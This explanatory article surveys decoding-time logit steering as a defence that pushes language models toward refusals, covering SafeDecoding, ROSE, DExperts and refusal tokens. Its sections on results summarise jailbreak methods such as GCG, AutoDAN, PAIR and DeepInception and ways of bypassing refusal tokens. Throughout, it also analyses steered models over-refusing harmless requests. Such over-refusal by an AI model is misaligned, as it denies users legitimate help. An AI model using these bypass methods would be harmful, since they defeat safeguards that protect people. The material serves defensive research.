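# What decoding-time logit steering can and cannot achieve as a safety mechanism

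## What is logit steering, and how can it make a model refuse?

Logit steering changes a language model's text as the model generates it. At each step, the model gives every possible next word or word fragment a raw score, called a logit, and software outside the model raises or lowers some of those scores before choosing what comes next. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training, don't change. Developers use the technique to keep text on topic, set its tone or exclude certain words. In safety work, it usually means raising the scores of the words that begin a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I", so that the model declines a harmful request it would otherwise have answered.

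### How a model picks its next token

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. At each step, the model reads the request and whatever it has written so far, then gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The decoder, the software that turns these scores into text, picks one token and adds it to the end. The model then reads the lengthened text and scores the whole vocabulary again. An ordinary decoder never revises earlier tokens, so each one it picks becomes part of what the model reads at every later step.

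A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a four-word vocabulary. The text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 44%, 33%, 15% and 8%.

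The decoder then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all", so it gives the same output for the same input. Its prose tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "that" comes up about one time in twelve. Most systems sample and adjust the randomness with a temperature, a number that divides every logit before softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 44% to 59%. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely, at between 23% and 27% each.

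### What a bias does to the odds

The basic operation in logit steering is adding a number to each token's logit. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, write it as softmax(ℓ + δ), where ℓ is the model's list of logits and δ is the list of numbers to add. They wanted to improve scores in mathematics and reasoning, but the operation is the same whatever its purpose.

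Suppose δ is *b* for one token and zero for all the others. Because $e^{z+b} = e^b \cdot e^z$, that token's term in the softmax formula grows by a factor of $e^b$ and every other term stays where it was. The token's odds, meaning its probability divided by the probability of everything else, therefore grow by exactly that factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{b} \cdot \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The formula also holds for a group of tokens that all receive the same *b*, where *p* is their combined probability. This is the relevant case for refusals, which can begin in several ways.

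If refusal openings hold 2% of the probability for a harmful request and all other openings hold 98%, the odds that the model begins with a refusal are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. A bias of *b* = 5 multiplies these odds by $e^5$, about 148, which raises them to 3.03. The probability of a refusal opening is then 3.03/4.03, or about 75%. With *b* = 1 it would be only 5%, and with *b* = 10 it would be 99.8%.

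Those magnitudes fit what developers see in practice. OpenAI lets users of some of its models set a bias from −100 to 100 for chosen tokens. An earlier version of OpenAI's help page describes trying to get the word "microwave" into generated recipes. A bias of 1 often had no effect, 5 worked, and 10 made the word appear too often.

A bias multiplies the odds of refusal that the model already has. If refusal openings start at 0.01% instead of 2%, the same *b* = 5 lifts them only to about 1.5%. Steering toward refusal therefore relies on the model still giving refusal words some probability after an attack has turned it toward compliance. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) observed this in the models they studied in *SafeDecoding*. The bias also affects harmless requests. If the model has a 0.1% chance of opening with a refusal when asked for a cake recipe, the same bias raises that chance to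 about 13%. A bias that ignores the request will therefore cause over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests. In their analysis, Cohen and colleagues make the more general point that the ideal correction to the logits depends on the prompt and the text so far, so one fixed list can only approximate it.

The effect of a bias also depends on the decoder's settings. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so a bias has no effect unless it changes which token that is. In the textbook's example, adding 1.5 to the logit of "that" raises its probability from 8% to 28%, but a greedy decoder still writes "all". Adding 1.8 makes it write "that" every time. When the decoder samples and divides the logits by the temperature τ after adding the bias *b*, the bias multiplies the token's odds by $e^{b/\tau}$, so the same bias has a larger effect at lower temperatures.

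Words and tokens also do not always match. OpenAI warns on its current page that a leading space or a capital letter can change how a word splits into tokens, and that a bias on one fragment affects every other word that contains it. Refusals have a similar problem, since "I" can begin both "I cannot help with that" and "I would be glad to". Biasing a single token may therefore have little effect on whether the model refuses, so safety methods tend to steer over a short run of tokens at the start of the answer, called the steering window, whose length is *m*.

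To measure how far a push has moved a model, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a steered distribution *p* and an original distribution *q* over the same tokens it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

and it is zero only when the two agree. In the 2% example it comes to about 2.4. The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its separate steps, averaged over the answers the steered model might write. A method that steers five tokens and then stops adds nothing to the total from the sixth token on, even if the text that follows is wholly unlike what the model would have written unaided. KL divergence tracks the size of the intervention and is a poor guide to the size of its effect.

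### Refusals, attacks and the counting of both

A refusal is an answer that declines a request. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a harmful request past a model's safety training, either by rewording the request or by changing the settings the model runs under. Prefilling means fixing the first tokens of the model's answer so that it has to continue from them. An attacker can prefill the start of a compliant answer, and a defender can prefill the start of a refusal. Logit steering makes chosen opening tokens more probable instead of fixing them.

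Researchers usually measure a defence by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as having drawn out harmful behaviour. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of these rates compare different quantities. The judge may be a person, a string-matching rule that looks for listed phrases, or a judge model, which is a second language model that scores the answer. Some studies give an attack one try at each request, while others allow many and keep the most successful. A drop from 65% to 40% between two papers may therefore reflect a difference in how they measured success.

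String matching is a particularly suspect way to measure whether a steered model refuses. A rule that labels any answer containing "I'm sorry" as safe will count a refusal whenever steering has put those words at the start, whatever follows them. A judge that reads the full answer avoids this error, though it makes others. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, on 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI test set.

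### From toxic words to refusals

Decoding-time steering predates the concern with jailbreaks. It comes from research on controlled generation, which tries to give a model's text a chosen property, such as a topic or a positive tone. Around 2020, safety work in this area focused on toxicity, because models such as GPT-2, trained on web text, could produce insults or racist remarks even after innocent prompts.

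*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which attaches a small classifier to GPT-2. At each token, PPLM computes which change in the model's internal activations would improve the classifier's score. It shifts the activations in that direction, usually three to ten times, before the model produces its logits. Unrestrained steering degrades the text into nonsense that still scores well, so PPLM also penalises KL divergence from the unsteered model. On openings that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output, PPLM reduced toxic continuations from 63.6% to 4.6%. Results on ordinary prompts were less consistent. For three that each named an ethnic or religious group, the rates went from 10%, 12% and 8% to 6%, 4% and 10% respectively.

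Those pauses slowed PPLM to about 3.1 seconds per token on a larger GPT-2 that needed only 0.06 seconds alone. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) cut this to 0.095 seconds by adjusting the next-token probabilities instead of the activations. A small model processes the text so far twice, once under a label for the wanted property and once under a label for its opposite. Bayes' rule then combines the two sets of predictions to give, for every candidate token at once, the probability that the text will have the wanted property if that token comes next. GeDi multiplies the main model's probability for the token by this probability raised to a power. This amounts to adding a bias to the token's logit, which, unlike a fixed list, is recomputed at every step.

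Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, made the addition explicit. They tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments, the expert, and another on about 160,000 toxic ones, the anti-expert. At each step their decoder samples from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})\big)$$

where $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. A token gains when the expert rates it above the anti-expert and loses in the opposite case. Where the two agree, the main model's preference stands.

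The test used 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. With the largest experts, the chance that an automatic classifier would label at least one of the 25 toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.128. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts a text, rose from 25.45 to 32.41. Higher perplexity roughly indicates less fluent text, but human raters who compared the outputs side by side found them as fluent as plain GPT-2's, so the rise may overstate the loss of fluency a reader would notice. GPT-2 is very small by present standards, so these numbers are of historical interest, but safety methods still use much the same formula with an expert model.

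The place where steering has to act has changed. Toxicity can enter a text at any token. Liu and colleagues give the example of the unfinished sentence "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", where the choice between "her" and "his" decides whether a violent scene follows. Because no one can tell in advance where such a choice will come, a detoxifying decoder has to run at every token and may disturb the prose anywhere.

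A refusal is usually recognizable from its first few words. When Qi and colleagues gave the HEx-PHI instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small chat model from Meta, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. This regularity makes steering toward refusal look efficient, since the decoder can get the first few tokens right and let the model finish. Both models are old, though, and with a model that refuses in more varied words, steering would have to target a wider range of openings. Qi and colleagues took the regularity as a sign of shallow safety alignment, meaning safety training whose effect lies mainly in those first tokens. If they are right, steering acts on the part of the answer where the model's own training was already strongest.

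### Other places to intervene

PPLM is a forerunner of logit steering but not strictly an example of it, because it changes the model's hidden states, the intermediate activations from which the logits are computed. Changing hidden states requires access to the model's internals, while a logit bias needs only a decoder that accepts one, and Cohen and colleagues note that several major hosted services document such a control. Evidence on which works better is mixed. In a topic-control test by Dathathri and colleagues, human annotators judged 47.8% of PPLM's passages to be on topic, against 35.7% for a method that only reweighted output words. The researchers reasoned that reweighting promotes the listed words but not related ones. In a toxicity test by Liu and colleagues, PPLM barely changed the chance of a toxic continuation, from 0.520 to 0.518, while DExperts cut it by three quarters. How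 well the steering signal distinguishes good tokens from bad seems to matter more than the layer where it is applied.

Retraining, unlike steering, changes the main model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training: pretraining on a vast body of text, tuning on instructions paired with good responses, and preference alignment, in which people mark the better of two answers and training moves the model toward it. Most of a chat model's tendency to refuse comes from such tuning, which can also affect text after the opening of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as the standard form at token positions 20 to 100, well after any refusal opening. Steering can also involve training, because some decoders rely on an expert model that someone has to train. But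 the main model's weights stay the same, and whoever runs the decoder can switch the steering off.

Finally, a filter decides whether to let text through without changing how the model generates it. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) models a deployed system as a language model between two filters, one that screens the prompt and one that blocks or alters the output, and counts a jailbreak as successful only if it gets past both. Banerjee (2025), in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, presents adjustment during generation as more proactive because it prevents the model from writing harmful text in the first place. An output filter has the advantage of being able to judge a complete answer, whereas a decoder has to commit to each token without knowing what the model will write next.

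## How do safety methods choose which tokens to push?

A decoder that steers toward refusal has to raise the logits of the right tokens for the right requests. The simplest design uses a list of refusal words that a developer chooses in advance, regardless of the request. Other designs calculate the adjustment for each request by comparing two sets of predictions, which may come from the original model and a more cautious copy of it, or from one model under two different prompts. Developers can also train a model to write a special refusal token before its answer, so that the decoder only has to adjust that token's probability.

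### A fixed list of refusal tokens

Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source library for running language models, describes a ready-made tool that lets developers set a fixed bias for each token or phrase they choose. The tool applies a single token's bias at every step of the answer. It applies a phrase's bias only to the last token, and only when the model has already written the rest of the phrase.

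This makes biasing a phrase a poor way to start a refusal. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with "I" 6% of the time, and follows "I" with "cannot" 30% of the time, so it opens with "I cannot" 1.8% of the time. A bias of 5 on the phrase raises the chance that "cannot" follows "I" to 98%, but the chance of opening with "I cannot" rises only to 5.9%, because 94% of answers still begin with another word. The manual suggests biasing the earlier parts of a phrase too. Adding a bias of 5 on "I" raises the chance of "I cannot" to 89%.

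The second bias also affects harmless answers because, as *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes, "I" is not specific to refusals. If the model opens 10% of its harmless answers with "I", a bias of 5 raises that to 94%, though most of those answers may still be helpful. Unless the developer adds a steering window, the tool keeps raising the probability of "I" until the answer ends. The same library can instead ban listed tokens at the start of an output. A developer could ban "Sure" this way, but the model might open with "Certainly" instead.

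A longer list doesn't remove the ambiguity. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) prints a refusal list of 26 entries, from phrases such as "I cannot" and "I must decline" to single words such as "policy", "illegal" and "dangerous". The researchers use the list for diagnosis, tracking how the logits of refusal words compare with those of compliance words as a model writes. Once the software has split the entries into tokens and discarded their order, the list contains digits and word fragments that are common in harmless text. The researchers accept this because they calibrate their measurements against harmless examples. A decoder that added a bias to the same tokens would lack this correction and could push the word "illegal" into an answer about parking.

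A fixed bias also works unevenly, since it only multiplies the existing odds of refusal. *Safety Offset Learning* computed the log-probability of the reply "I can't fulfill that request." for 658 rewritten prompts that had drawn no detectable refusal from a safety-trained model, and for their original versions. The log-probability averaged −8.4 for the rewritten prompts and −24.5 for the originals, which corresponds to a factor of about ten million in probability. A bias that made the model refuse the rewritten prompts could leave its answers to the originals unchanged.

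*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) computes token scores from statistics on a labelled collection of texts instead of using a handwritten list, so no one has to guess which words matter or train a second model. Like a handwritten list, the table of scores is built before any request arrives.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of refusal openings without pushing any tokens. The method is meant to allow high-temperature sampling, for varied text, without losing refusals that the model would have given under greedy decoding. The decoder first writes a few tokens greedily and compares them with the list. If the text still matches a known refusal opening, the decoder completes the greedy answer and returns it. At the first mismatch, it discards the trial text and samples an answer in the ordinary way. An ambiguous first word such as "I" prolongs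 the check slightly, until the next tokens usually show whether the answer is a refusal, but it doesn't distort the answer. The list combines phrases from an existing refusal detector, some handwritten openings, and others mined from each model's own refusals. The researchers kept mined openings only if they rarely matched answers that a classifier had labelled as non-refusals. The method can only preserve a refusal, so it doesn't help when an attack has turned the greedy answer toward compliance.

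Another option is to keep the fixed bias but apply it only to suspicious requests. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, propose this as one use for a detector that reads a model's internal activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into separate features, on a small Llama model and found 134 features that respond to meaningful content in harmful prompts. When enough of these respond, the system can either force a fixed refusal or bias the logits toward refusal tokens. Aswal and Hudelot expect the bias to give finer control and less over-refusal, but they tested only the detector. Their best rule, which required eight features to respond to the same token, caught 78.8% of the jailbreak prompts but also flagged 21.6% of the harmless ones. A bias triggered by this rule would therefore push toward refusal on about one in five harmless requests, which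 is still a lot, though better than pushing on all of them.

### A more cautious copy of the model

SafeDecoding, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses an expert model to choose which tokens to push. To train this expert, the researchers wrote 36 harmful queries, two for each of 18 categories such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. They had the original model answer each query twice and used GPT-4 to keep only the answers that explicitly refused, which left at most 72 examples. They then tuned a copy of the model on these examples with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The tuning took less than a minute per model. One of the five models, Dolphin, had almost no safety training and rarely refused, so they gave it a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) telling it to reject requests.

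Xu and colleagues trained their expert model on refusals written by the original model. They avoided public collections of safety examples because tuning on someone else's text shifts a model's word choices, especially in the first few tokens. The decoder mixes the predictions of the expert and the original model, and if their phrasing differs too much, it may pick a token that is hard to continue from grammatically. An expert trained on the original model's own refusals differs from it mainly in how often it refuses.

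When a request arrives, both models read it and rank the vocabulary by probability. The decoder builds a set of candidates from the overlap of the two rankings. It compares the top *k* tokens of each, starting from a small *k* and increasing it until the two lists have at least *c* tokens in common. In symbols, where $V^k$ and $V'^k$ are the top *k* tokens of the original and the expert, it takes the smallest *k* for which

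$$|V^k \cap V'^k| \geq c$$

The decoder considers only tokens that are on both models' lists. The original model's list should contain good openings for ordinary requests, and the expert's should contain good refusals. Xu and colleagues set *c* to 5. A very small value would leave the decoder little choice and make answers less varied and less helpful.

Each candidate *x* then gets a new value:

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\big(p'(x) - p(x)\big)$$

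where *p* is the original model's probability and *p′* the expert's. With α = 0 the formula returns the original model's probabilities, and with α = 1 the expert's. Xu and colleagues use α = 3, which goes past the expert: the decoder takes the direction in which the expert differs from the original and moves three times as far. A last step rescales the values to sum to one.

The decoder does this for the first two tokens only (*m* = 2). From the third token on, the original model continues alone with greedy decoding.

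Xu and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the steering window short. Steering at every step could make answers too cautious to be helpful for harmless requests, and it would require running two models for the whole answer. They believe two tokens can be enough because earlier research on attacks found that making a model begin with an affirmative phrase is often enough to make it comply. A refusal opening might similarly lead the model to refuse, but this inference from attacks to defences needs its own evidence. In their tests on Vicuna, an early open chat model, performance levelled off at *m* = 2 and α = 3. It kept improving with *c* up to about 7, slightly more than the 5 they chose.

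Two tokens also happen to suit the models of that period. They cover "I cannot", one of the stock openings that Qi and colleagues found in Llama-2's refusals. In a refusal that begins "I'm sorry, but I", the first two tokens end before "sorry".

### One step of SafeDecoding, worked through

Suppose an attack has made the original model very likely to comply. It gives "Sure" a probability of 0.90, "I" 0.06 and "Sorry" 0.04, and everything else rounds to zero. The expert gives the same three tokens 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. All three are in the top three of both models, so they are all candidates. With α = 3, the formula gives:

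| Token | Original *p* | Expert *p′* | *p* + 3(*p′* − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.90 | 0.10 | −1.50 |
| I | 0.06 | 0.60 | 1.68 |
| Sorry | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

These values sum to one, but they aren't probabilities, since one is negative and another is above one. This doesn't matter for greedy decoding, which only picks the token with the largest value, in this case "I". Both models are then run on the request followed by "I", and the decoder repeats the calculation to choose the second token.

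Sampling is less straightforward, because a decoder can't draw a token with a probability of −1.5. The values already sum to one, so rescaling them doesn't help, and the software needs another rule. If it sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest, "I" gets 67%, "Sorry" gets 33% and "Sure" can't occur. If it applies softmax instead, "I" gets 68%, "Sorry" 29% and "Sure" 3%. The two rules give similar results for a single answer, but under softmax an attacker who can ask 25 times has about an even chance of seeing "Sure" at least once.

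With α = 3, a token's value turns negative whenever the expert assigns it less than two thirds of the probability that the original model does. This can easily happen on harmless requests. If the original model assigns "Sure", "Here" and "To" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expert assigns them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, their values are −0.1, 0.6 and 0.5. The answer then opens with "Here" instead of "Sure", which probably doesn't matter to readers.

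It matters more if the expert leans toward refusing harmless requests. Divide all openings into refusals and non-refusals, and let *r* and *r′* be the probabilities of refusal under the original and the expert. The combined value for refusal exceeds one half when

$$r' > \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,r$$

If the original model would almost never refuse, the combination refuses once the expert gives refusal a 17% chance, even though both models give answering a higher probability. The formula alone should therefore make the combination refuse more harmless requests than the expert does when it decodes greedily on its own.

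Xu and colleagues found that SafeDecoding stayed almost as helpful as the original Vicuna, even though its expert model refuses many harmless prompts. On MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to ordinary tasks out of 10, the original Vicuna scored 6.70, SafeDecoding scored 6.63, and the expert alone scored 3.46 because of its refusals. Something other than the formula must therefore keep SafeDecoding from refusing harmless requests. The overlap rule is a likely reason. When someone asks for a cake recipe, the original model ranks many helpful openings above any refusal, so the two models' lists may share five tokens before a refusal word is included. Under attack, refusal words tend to stay near the top of the original model's list, so they are included. Returning to the original model after two tokens probably helps too, since an answer that starts with "I" can still be useful.

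SafeDecoding's formula resembles the one in DExperts, but it uses the original model in place of a specially tuned anti-expert and combines probabilities instead of logits. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the DExperts method can't produce negative probabilities. In the worked step, the logit version with α = 3 would give "I" 78%, "Sorry" 22% and "Sure" about 0.002%.

Combining logits can, however, give rare tokens too much probability. Suppose an irrelevant token has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a thousand under the expert. With α = 3, the logit version amplifies this thousandfold increase so much that the token would take 93% of the total probability. Under SafeDecoding's formula, its value is 0.003. A decoder that combines logits at this strength needs a filter such as the overlap rule to keep such tokens out.

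### The same model under two prompts

Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, get both sets of predictions from one model. Their starting point was the observation that changing a few words in a system prompt could make a model's answers much less safe. ROSE turns this sensitivity into a signal. The decoder runs the model on the request twice, once under a normal system prompt and once under a "reverse" prompt that invites harmful answers. It then chooses the next token from

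$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z - \alpha\,\hat z\big)$$

where $z$ holds the logits under the normal prompt, $\hat z$ those under the reverse prompt, and α sets the strength. The decoder adds the chosen token to both versions of the text and repeats the process until the answer ends.

Suppose the normal prompt gives "Sure" a logit of 3 and "I" a logit of 2, so the model opens with "I" 27% of the time. Under the reverse prompt, "Sure" rises to 5 and "I" falls to 0. With α = 0.5, the new logits are 0.5 and 2, which raises the probability of opening with "I" to 82%.

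ROSE resembles GeDi, but it uses the main model instead of a small one and prompts instead of labels, so it needs no training. Zhong and colleagues tried building the reverse prompt from random words and by swapping key words for their opposites. A version rewritten by hand into fluent text generally worked best.

On most tokens of a harmless answer, the two prompts will produce nearly the same logits. Where the logits are identical, the subtraction leaves $(1-\alpha)z$. With α = 0.5, that halves every logit, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature. This doesn't affect greedy decoding, which Zhong and colleagues used, because the order of the tokens stays the same. A system that samples would produce more random text throughout, including where safety isn't at issue. At α = 1 the logits would cancel entirely, and above 1 the order would reverse. DExperts doesn't have this problem,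 because it subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and not from the main model's.

ROSE's measured gains depend heavily on the test. When ChatGPT scored the safety of answers by Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, ROSE added up to about 14 percentage points. On SafetyBench, which uses multiple-choice questions about safety, the average gain across models was about one point. ROSE also did well on general tasks, with a gain of about 6 points on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the reverse prompt brings out generally bad answers as well as harmful ones, so subtracting its effect improves overall quality. The safety tests mostly use plainly worded harmful questions, so they are a poor guide to how ROSE would do against a jailbreak. The main safety comparison also used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, leaving out the harmless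 prompts that resemble them, so it can't show whether ROSE refuses too much.

Later work has reintroduced training. Howard and colleagues describe Adversarial Contrastive Decoding, which learns a safe prompt and an adversarial one and contrasts them. Both are "soft" prompts, strings of numbers that the model takes as input in place of words. They also describe SafeInfer, which amplifies safety signals in the model's hidden states and then takes safety into account when selecting tokens.

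### A token that means refusal

Much of the difficulty so far arises because no single English word reliably marks a refusal. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, avoid this by adding two tokens with no other meaning to the vocabulary. In training, they put a "refuse" token before every answer that declines and a "respond" token before every other answer. The model learns to start each answer with one of these tokens and continue accordingly.

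At run time, the decoder outputs the refuse token if its probability exceeds a threshold *T*. Lowering *T* produces more refusals without retraining. Jain and colleagues give the example of a user asking when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the model replies that H. G. Wells wrote the book, but with a high threshold it gives a date without correcting the error. They use "refusal" broadly, for any request that a model shouldn't simply fulfil.

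A threshold does the same work as a logit bias. If nearly all the probability lies on the two special tokens and the decoder is greedy, a bias of *b* on the refuse token makes the model refuse whenever that token's original probability exceeds

$$T = \frac{1}{1+e^{b}}$$

A threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a bias of about 2.2, and a bias of 4 corresponds to a threshold of about 0.018. Jain and colleagues mostly used thresholds but report that a bias also works.

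Llama-3 8B was tuned on general conversations and CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should turn down for different reasons. CoCoNot includes about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 "contrast" examples, which look like requests to refuse but aren't. The test had 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 contrast requests to answer, with Llama-3.1 70B as the judge model. Adding the token in training raised the F1 score from 0.918 to 0.940 before any threshold was adjusted. F1 combines the share of the model's refusals that are correct with the share of needed refusals it gives.

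In another version, the model had a separate refuse token for each of CoCoNot's five categories. Two categories had low refusal rates: requests that treat the model as a person with opinions or experiences, and questions with no determinate answer. Setting the threshold *T* to 0.1 for those two raised their refusal rates from 85.2% to 90.1% and from 85.6% to 93.6%, respectively. Wrongful refusals of contrast requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. In the model with a single refuse token, the same threshold led to wrongful refusals of 22.8% of contrast requests. Finding a good threshold takes little compute, because a developer can check which special token the model would write for each test request without generating the answers.

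The experiment is less informative for the safety category, because the model refused 99.2% of those requests before any adjustment, leaving almost no room for improvement, and the requests weren't jailbreaks. Jain and colleagues explicitly assume that users have no malicious intent. They also acknowledge that someone able to insert the respond token could bypass the mechanism, and that a hosted service shouldn't let users do so. Their results are good evidence that a developer can tune refusal with one number, but weak evidence that this control would resist an attacker.

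The special token doesn't guarantee the matching answer either. The judge counted 29 ordinary responses among the 1,048 test answers that began with the refuse token, and 46 refusals among the 323 that began with the respond token. Many of the 29 came from the category about treating the model as a person. Asked for its personal opinion on climate change, for example, the model disclaimed having opinions and then summarised the scientific consensus. That is probably the best available answer, but it doesn't fit neatly under either label.

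### What each design requires

The designs differ in how much work they require before deployment and how much computation they add to each answer. Much of the added computation is extra forward passes. A forward pass is one run of a model to produce the logits for the next token.

| Design | Preparation | Added work per answer | Tokens it steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias | A token list and a strength | Almost none | Whichever the developer chooses |
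| SafeDecoding | Self-written refusals and brief tuning of an expert | A pass through the expert for each of two tokens | The first two |
| ROSE | A reverse prompt | A second pass for every token | All of them |
| Refusal token | Tuning the main model on labelled answers | A check on one probability | One, before the answer begins |

A fixed bias is the only one of these methods that a customer of a hosted model may be able to set up without the provider's help. SafeDecoding needs the ranked probabilities of both the original model and the expert, and the two must share a vocabulary. One expert can sometimes serve several models. Xu and colleagues tuned a "universal" expert from Vicuna on refusals gathered from several models, and it worked about as well as the separate experts for Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco. This was a fairly easy test, because all three belong to the Llama family and use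 the same tokens. The refusal token stretches the definition of steering somewhat, because the weights stay fixed while the model writes, but the model must first be trained to make the steering possible. A developer therefore can't quickly add it to a finished model.

The methods also differ in how they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and an attack can target any of these mechanisms. A plain fixed bias makes no such distinction, so an attack has none to exploit, but the bias also worsens responses to harmless requests. SafeDecoding relies on an expert trained on refusals to 36 queries, which has to recognise harm in requests that look nothing like them. ROSE relies on the difference between the logits under a normal prompt and a reverse one. If a jailbreak makes the model comply under the normal prompt just as it does under the reverse one, the two sets of logits converge and subtracting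 them does almost nothing to favour safer tokens. With a refusal token, the decoder relies on a single probability, which falls when an attack makes the model confident it should respond. The developer can only compensate by setting the threshold low enough to catch harmless requests too.

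## How well does it work against hostile prompts and random sampling?

In its first tests, in 2024, SafeDecoding blocked nearly all of the jailbreaks that had worked on Vicuna. Later tests with newer models and attacks found a much smaller benefit. Even without an attack, sampling at a high temperature can make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A brief check before sampling restores most of these refusals. None of these experiments included an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it.

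### SafeDecoding's first results

Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding on Vicuna, Llama 2, Guanaco, Falcon and Dolphin, five open models from 2023 with about seven billion parameters each. They used six kinds of attack. GCG and AutoDAN search automatically for prompts that make a model comply, while PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. SAP30 is a collection of partly machine-written attack prompts, and DeepInception and "Template" insert the request into ready-made text. For GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, the researchers generated attack prompts for each model from the same 50 harmful requests, so each success adds two percentage points to the attack success rate.

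The table shows the attack success rates for Vicuna and Llama 2. The number in brackets is the average harm score, from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm).

| Attack | Vicuna alone | Vicuna with SafeDecoding | Llama 2 alone | Llama 2 with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% (4.70) | 4% (1.12) | 32% (2.48) | 0% (1.00) |
| AutoDAN | 88% (4.92) | 0% (1.08) | 2% (1.08) | 0% (1.00) |
| PAIR | 88% (4.66) | 4% (1.22) | 18% (1.18) | 4% (1.14) |
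| DeepInception | 100% (3.62) | 0% (1.08) | 10% (1.18) | 0% (1.00) |
| SAP30 | 83% (4.18) | 9% (1.34) | 0% (1.00) | 0% (1.00) |
| Template | 40% (3.63) | 5% (1.44) | 0% (1.06) | 0% (1.02) |

Vicuna had weak safety training, so steering could improve its safety much more. Llama 2 already resisted most of these prompts, so its results are weaker evidence about how well steering works.

The researchers also tested six other defences on Vicuna. One of them, a perplexity filter, rejects prompts that read like gibberish. It stopped every GCG prompt but had no effect on the other five attacks. DeepInception succeeded at least 88% of the time against each of the six defences, compared with 0% against SafeDecoding.

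SafeDecoding also did better than its expert model alone. When the expert answered the Vicuna attack prompts by itself, GCG and AutoDAN each succeeded 8% of the time and PAIR 18%. This fits the formula, which with α = 3 favours refusal much more strongly than the expert does. Asking the expert to classify prompts as harmful or not worked much worse, with AutoDAN succeeding 70% of the time and DeepInception 98%. The expert was evidently better at starting a refusal than at recognising an attack when asked. With Llama 2, the model often ignored the classification instruction and answered the harmful query.

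Steering worked well on Guanaco and Falcon, though less completely, cutting the success rates of the six attacks from 59–100% to 0–18%. Dolphin, which has almost no safety training, remained easy to attack. With steering, 66% of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, succeeded even without a jailbreak, down from 90%. DeepInception succeeded every time with or without steering, and its harm score rose from 3.04 to 3.60 with steering. Dolphin's steered results for GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR come from prompts made for Llama 2, so those improvements may partly reflect prompts that fit Dolphin less well.

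The overlap rule is a likely reason for Dolphin's poor results, since a model that rarely refuses may rank refusal words too low for them to qualify.

### How to count a successful attack

The percentages in the table come from string matching against a list of refusal phrases. The list includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "As an", so a harmful answer containing "As an alternative" would count as safe.

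The larger problem is that SafeDecoding makes these phrases more likely, even in answers that go on to comply. This gives it an advantage over defences, such as rewording the user's prompt, that don't insert stock phrases.

String matching can also make a defence look worse than it is. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) notes that a keyword judge can miss creative or implicit refusals, and also reports a judge model's results. Xu and colleagues tried one alternative defence that splits the words of a prompt into smaller tokens. When Llama 2 used it, for example, DeepInception had a success rate of 40% but an average harm score of only 1.16. The supposed successes can't have averaged more than about 1.4, so most were probably evasive or off-topic answers.

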